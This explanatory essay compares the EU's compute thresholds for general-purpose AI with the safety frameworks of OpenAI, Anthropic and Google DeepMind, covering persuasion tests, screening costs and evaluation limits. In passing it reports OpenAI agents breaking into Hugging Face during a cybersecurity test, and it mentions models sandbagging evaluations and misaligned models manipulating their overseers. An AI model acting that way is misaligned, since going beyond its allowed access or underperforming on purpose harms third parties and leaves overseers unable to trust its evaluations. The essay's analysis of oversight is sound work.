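According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions. Training it must have taken more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. It must also be able to generate language, as text or audio, or to turn text into images or video.

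The European Commission chose these kinds of output because they let a model generate flexible content for a wide range of tasks. Turing favoured typed conversation for a similar reason. Unlike a model that only predicts tomorrow's temperatures, a model that writes text can at least attempt a contract, a recipe or a computer program.

A model meets the second condition if it can generate language, however poorly, so it is mainly the computing threshold that excludes weak models. OLMo 2, for example, had learned good grammar after 25 billion tokens of training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 7 billion parameters reaches that point after about 10^21 operations, a hundredth of the threshold.

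An earlier working paper set the threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. Two example models in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* show what the tenfold rise changed. Model A is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

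Model A's training compute is above the draft threshold but below the final one, so Model A is not presumed to be general-purpose under the final test. Model H has only 1 billion parameters, but its training took 370,000 hours of processor time, or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It meets both conditions. Model H is smaller than Model A, but the final test covers only Model H because it took almost nine times as much computation to train.

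Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that meets both conditions can still fall outside the rules if it does only a narrow set of tasks competently. The guidelines give the example of a model trained specifically to transcribe speech, which may produce excellent sentences, but the speaker supplies their content. A model below the computing threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks, so Model A might qualify.

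These exceptions depend on what counts as "significant generality", which the guidelines do not define (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A weather model probably falls outside the rules. AlphaFold 3, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies as general-purpose AI, is a harder case because it outputs molecular structures rather than language.

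The main duties for a developer whose model meets the test are to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission exempts some open-source models from some of these duties.

The Act has a separate, higher test for models that pose systemic risk, which does not involve language. The law presumes that a model has capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, 100 times the lower threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold and can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious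 incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Commission's guidance still included both thresholds in April 2026, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What triggers a company's safeguards

The leading AI companies have their own safety frameworks. The thresholds in these frameworks mostly describe dangerous things that a model could do or help someone do.

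OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of the areas it tracks. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

| Company | Areas with a threshold | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Having the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant |
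| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

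*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the OpenAI example, the High level for self-improvement. Apart from Google DeepMind's level for manipulation, none of these thresholds depends on skill with language. A model may need to read and write well to cross them, but every recent model from these companies does.

Some thresholds concern results rather than test scores. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if two years' normal AI progress happens in one year and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year's progress improved capability as much as a ninefold increase in computing power would, two years' progress would match an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

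Google DeepMind uses general measures to help decide whether an updated model needs another full assessment. It considers the model's size, the types of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. The assessment itself uses tests designed around particular threats. OpenAI separates the two kinds of measure into different documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, relies on the computing thresholds in laws, while its *Preparedness Framework* does not.

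OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks is a threshold based on tasks. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI says a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to receive the rating.

The UK AI Security Institute later reported supporting evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). Both models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded at the test.

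### When skill with language is the danger

Persuasion is an exception, because a model does it mainly by using language well. Even superficial features of text can change what people believe. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the length of explanations had this effect. A model that could reliably change people's beliefs and behaviour might be dangerous even if it could not program.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework included persuasion as a risk category. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the category's Critical level, which applied to a model that could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company now handles persuasion through rules for how its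 models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Fortune reported that it would also monitor how people used the models after release.

Mowshowitz accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but argues that this does not excuse OpenAI from tracking it. The objection is reasonable, because OpenAI can investigate misuse only after people start using a model, while a test before release could give some warning.

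Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and still calls it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if severe harm could reasonably follow. The company recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for such a model, because the harm would develop more slowly than in a cyberattack and society could defend itself in other ways.

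In a study that Google DeepMind described in March 2026, researchers measured this ability directly:

1. They recruited participants and recorded their attitudes on a topic.
2. They randomly assigned each participant to a comparison group without AI, to a model with explicit instructions to steer people, or to a model without them.
3. They measured the participants' attitudes again, and tested whether their behaviour had changed too.
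4. They told the participants what the study had been about.

The comparison group matters because people may change their minds for other reasons. If support for a risky investment rises by 12 points after people talk to the model and by 5 points in the comparison group, the model's effect is 7 points. The researchers also measured how often a model tried to manipulate people, since a model may have the ability but rarely use it.

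Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for persuasion. It mentions manipulation as something a misaligned model might do to its users or to the staff who oversee it. For that risk, a developer might have to show that its models have no tendency to deceive or manipulate people. Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society cover risks outside the framework.

The three companies therefore disagree about whether persuasion could cause harm on a large enough scale to need its own threshold. The study suggests that persuasive ability can be measured, but it does not show how much harm that ability would do outside an experiment. Even for persuasion, writing quality would be a poor trigger, because a manipulation threshold has to identify the models that change what people do.

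### Cheap screens and costly triggers

The European test screens for models that need attention, while the company thresholds determine when a developer must adopt safeguards. A false alarm is much less serious in screening, where it means that a developer has to write some extra documents.

The safeguards for a Critical model take far more time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures the company took in August, after early evidence that Astra might be Critical and after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

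An example shows how these costs affect the choice of indicator. Suppose that 1,010 models can generate language and 10 of them are dangerous. A rule that covers all 1,010 creates 1,000 false alarms. A direct test costs 5 units per model, catches 9 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly flags 50 (5%) of the harmless ones.

| Cost of the duty per model | Broad rule: spent on false alarms | Direct test: spent on false alarms and testing |
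|---|---|---|
| 1 unit (paperwork) | 1,000 | 50 + 5,050 = 5,100 |
| 100 units (strict safeguards) | 100,000 | 5,000 + 5,050 = 10,050 |

If models that meet the threshold only have to file paperwork, testing every model would cost more than it saved. If they need strict safeguards, the broad rule costs about 90,000 units more and catches one extra dangerous model. That might be worthwhile if the model could help someone start a pandemic. But a government that chose the broad rule would be putting safeguards on every language model, not using language to decide which ones needed them.

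The two methods can be combined by using a simple screen to choose which models to test directly. Above all, the screen should miss very few dangerous models, because nobody will test the ones it leaves out. A screen based only on language would miss a specialised biology model that produces no text, even if the model could help someone design a weapon. Screening should therefore also consider a model's training data and what it can output besides text.

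### Tests that arrive late or wear out

Direct tests also have problems. Developers can run them only on a model that is at least partly trained, while the proposed limits based on prediction loss could apply earlier in training. The tests can be dangerous too, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools, so it added some safeguards only after the break-in.

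Fixed tests also go out of date. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. The company dropped this approach in 2024 because such tests could miss new risks or lead to too much caution, and because its most accurate tests changed often. It also stopped requiring a fixed safety margin between a model's measured ability and the threshold, since the science of testing was not good enough to determine how large the margin should be.

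Newer tests have not fully solved the problem. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for AI research, but said such conclusions were becoming more subjective and harder to reach with confidence. A model might also do badly on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists as an area for further research. Once a model succeeds in every run of a test, as the Astra models did on the UK institute's hardest network, that test cannot show how much better the next model is.

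Language ability is no substitute, since it wore out as an indicator long before these tests did. A better response to late results is to act before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which should warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If ability on some measure doubles every d months and assessments are m months apart, the warning should come at

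alert level = critical level × 2^(−m/d)

For example, if ability doubles every four months and assessments are six months apart, the alert level should be about 35% of the critical level. If progress is faster, the alert level must be lower or the assessments more frequent, and Google DeepMind says it may adjust both. The calculation assumes that progress is steady and that the scale is meaningful. Anthropic's experience with safety margins suggests that developers often cannot be sure of either.

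Developers can also stop treating a single test as decisive. Anthropic now bases its recommendations for the industry on whether a developer can make a strong argument that its models are safe, using whatever evidence is current. OpenAI is moving in the same direction, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run.

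Arguments are more flexible than tests but easier to distort. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to accept a weak argument. Anthropic itself warns that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that framework, criticises its reliance on the company's own judgement.

Outside testing, like the UK institute's, reduces this problem. Anthropic has committed to getting an outside review of a risk report at least when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but the company's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still decide whether the assessment is good enough.
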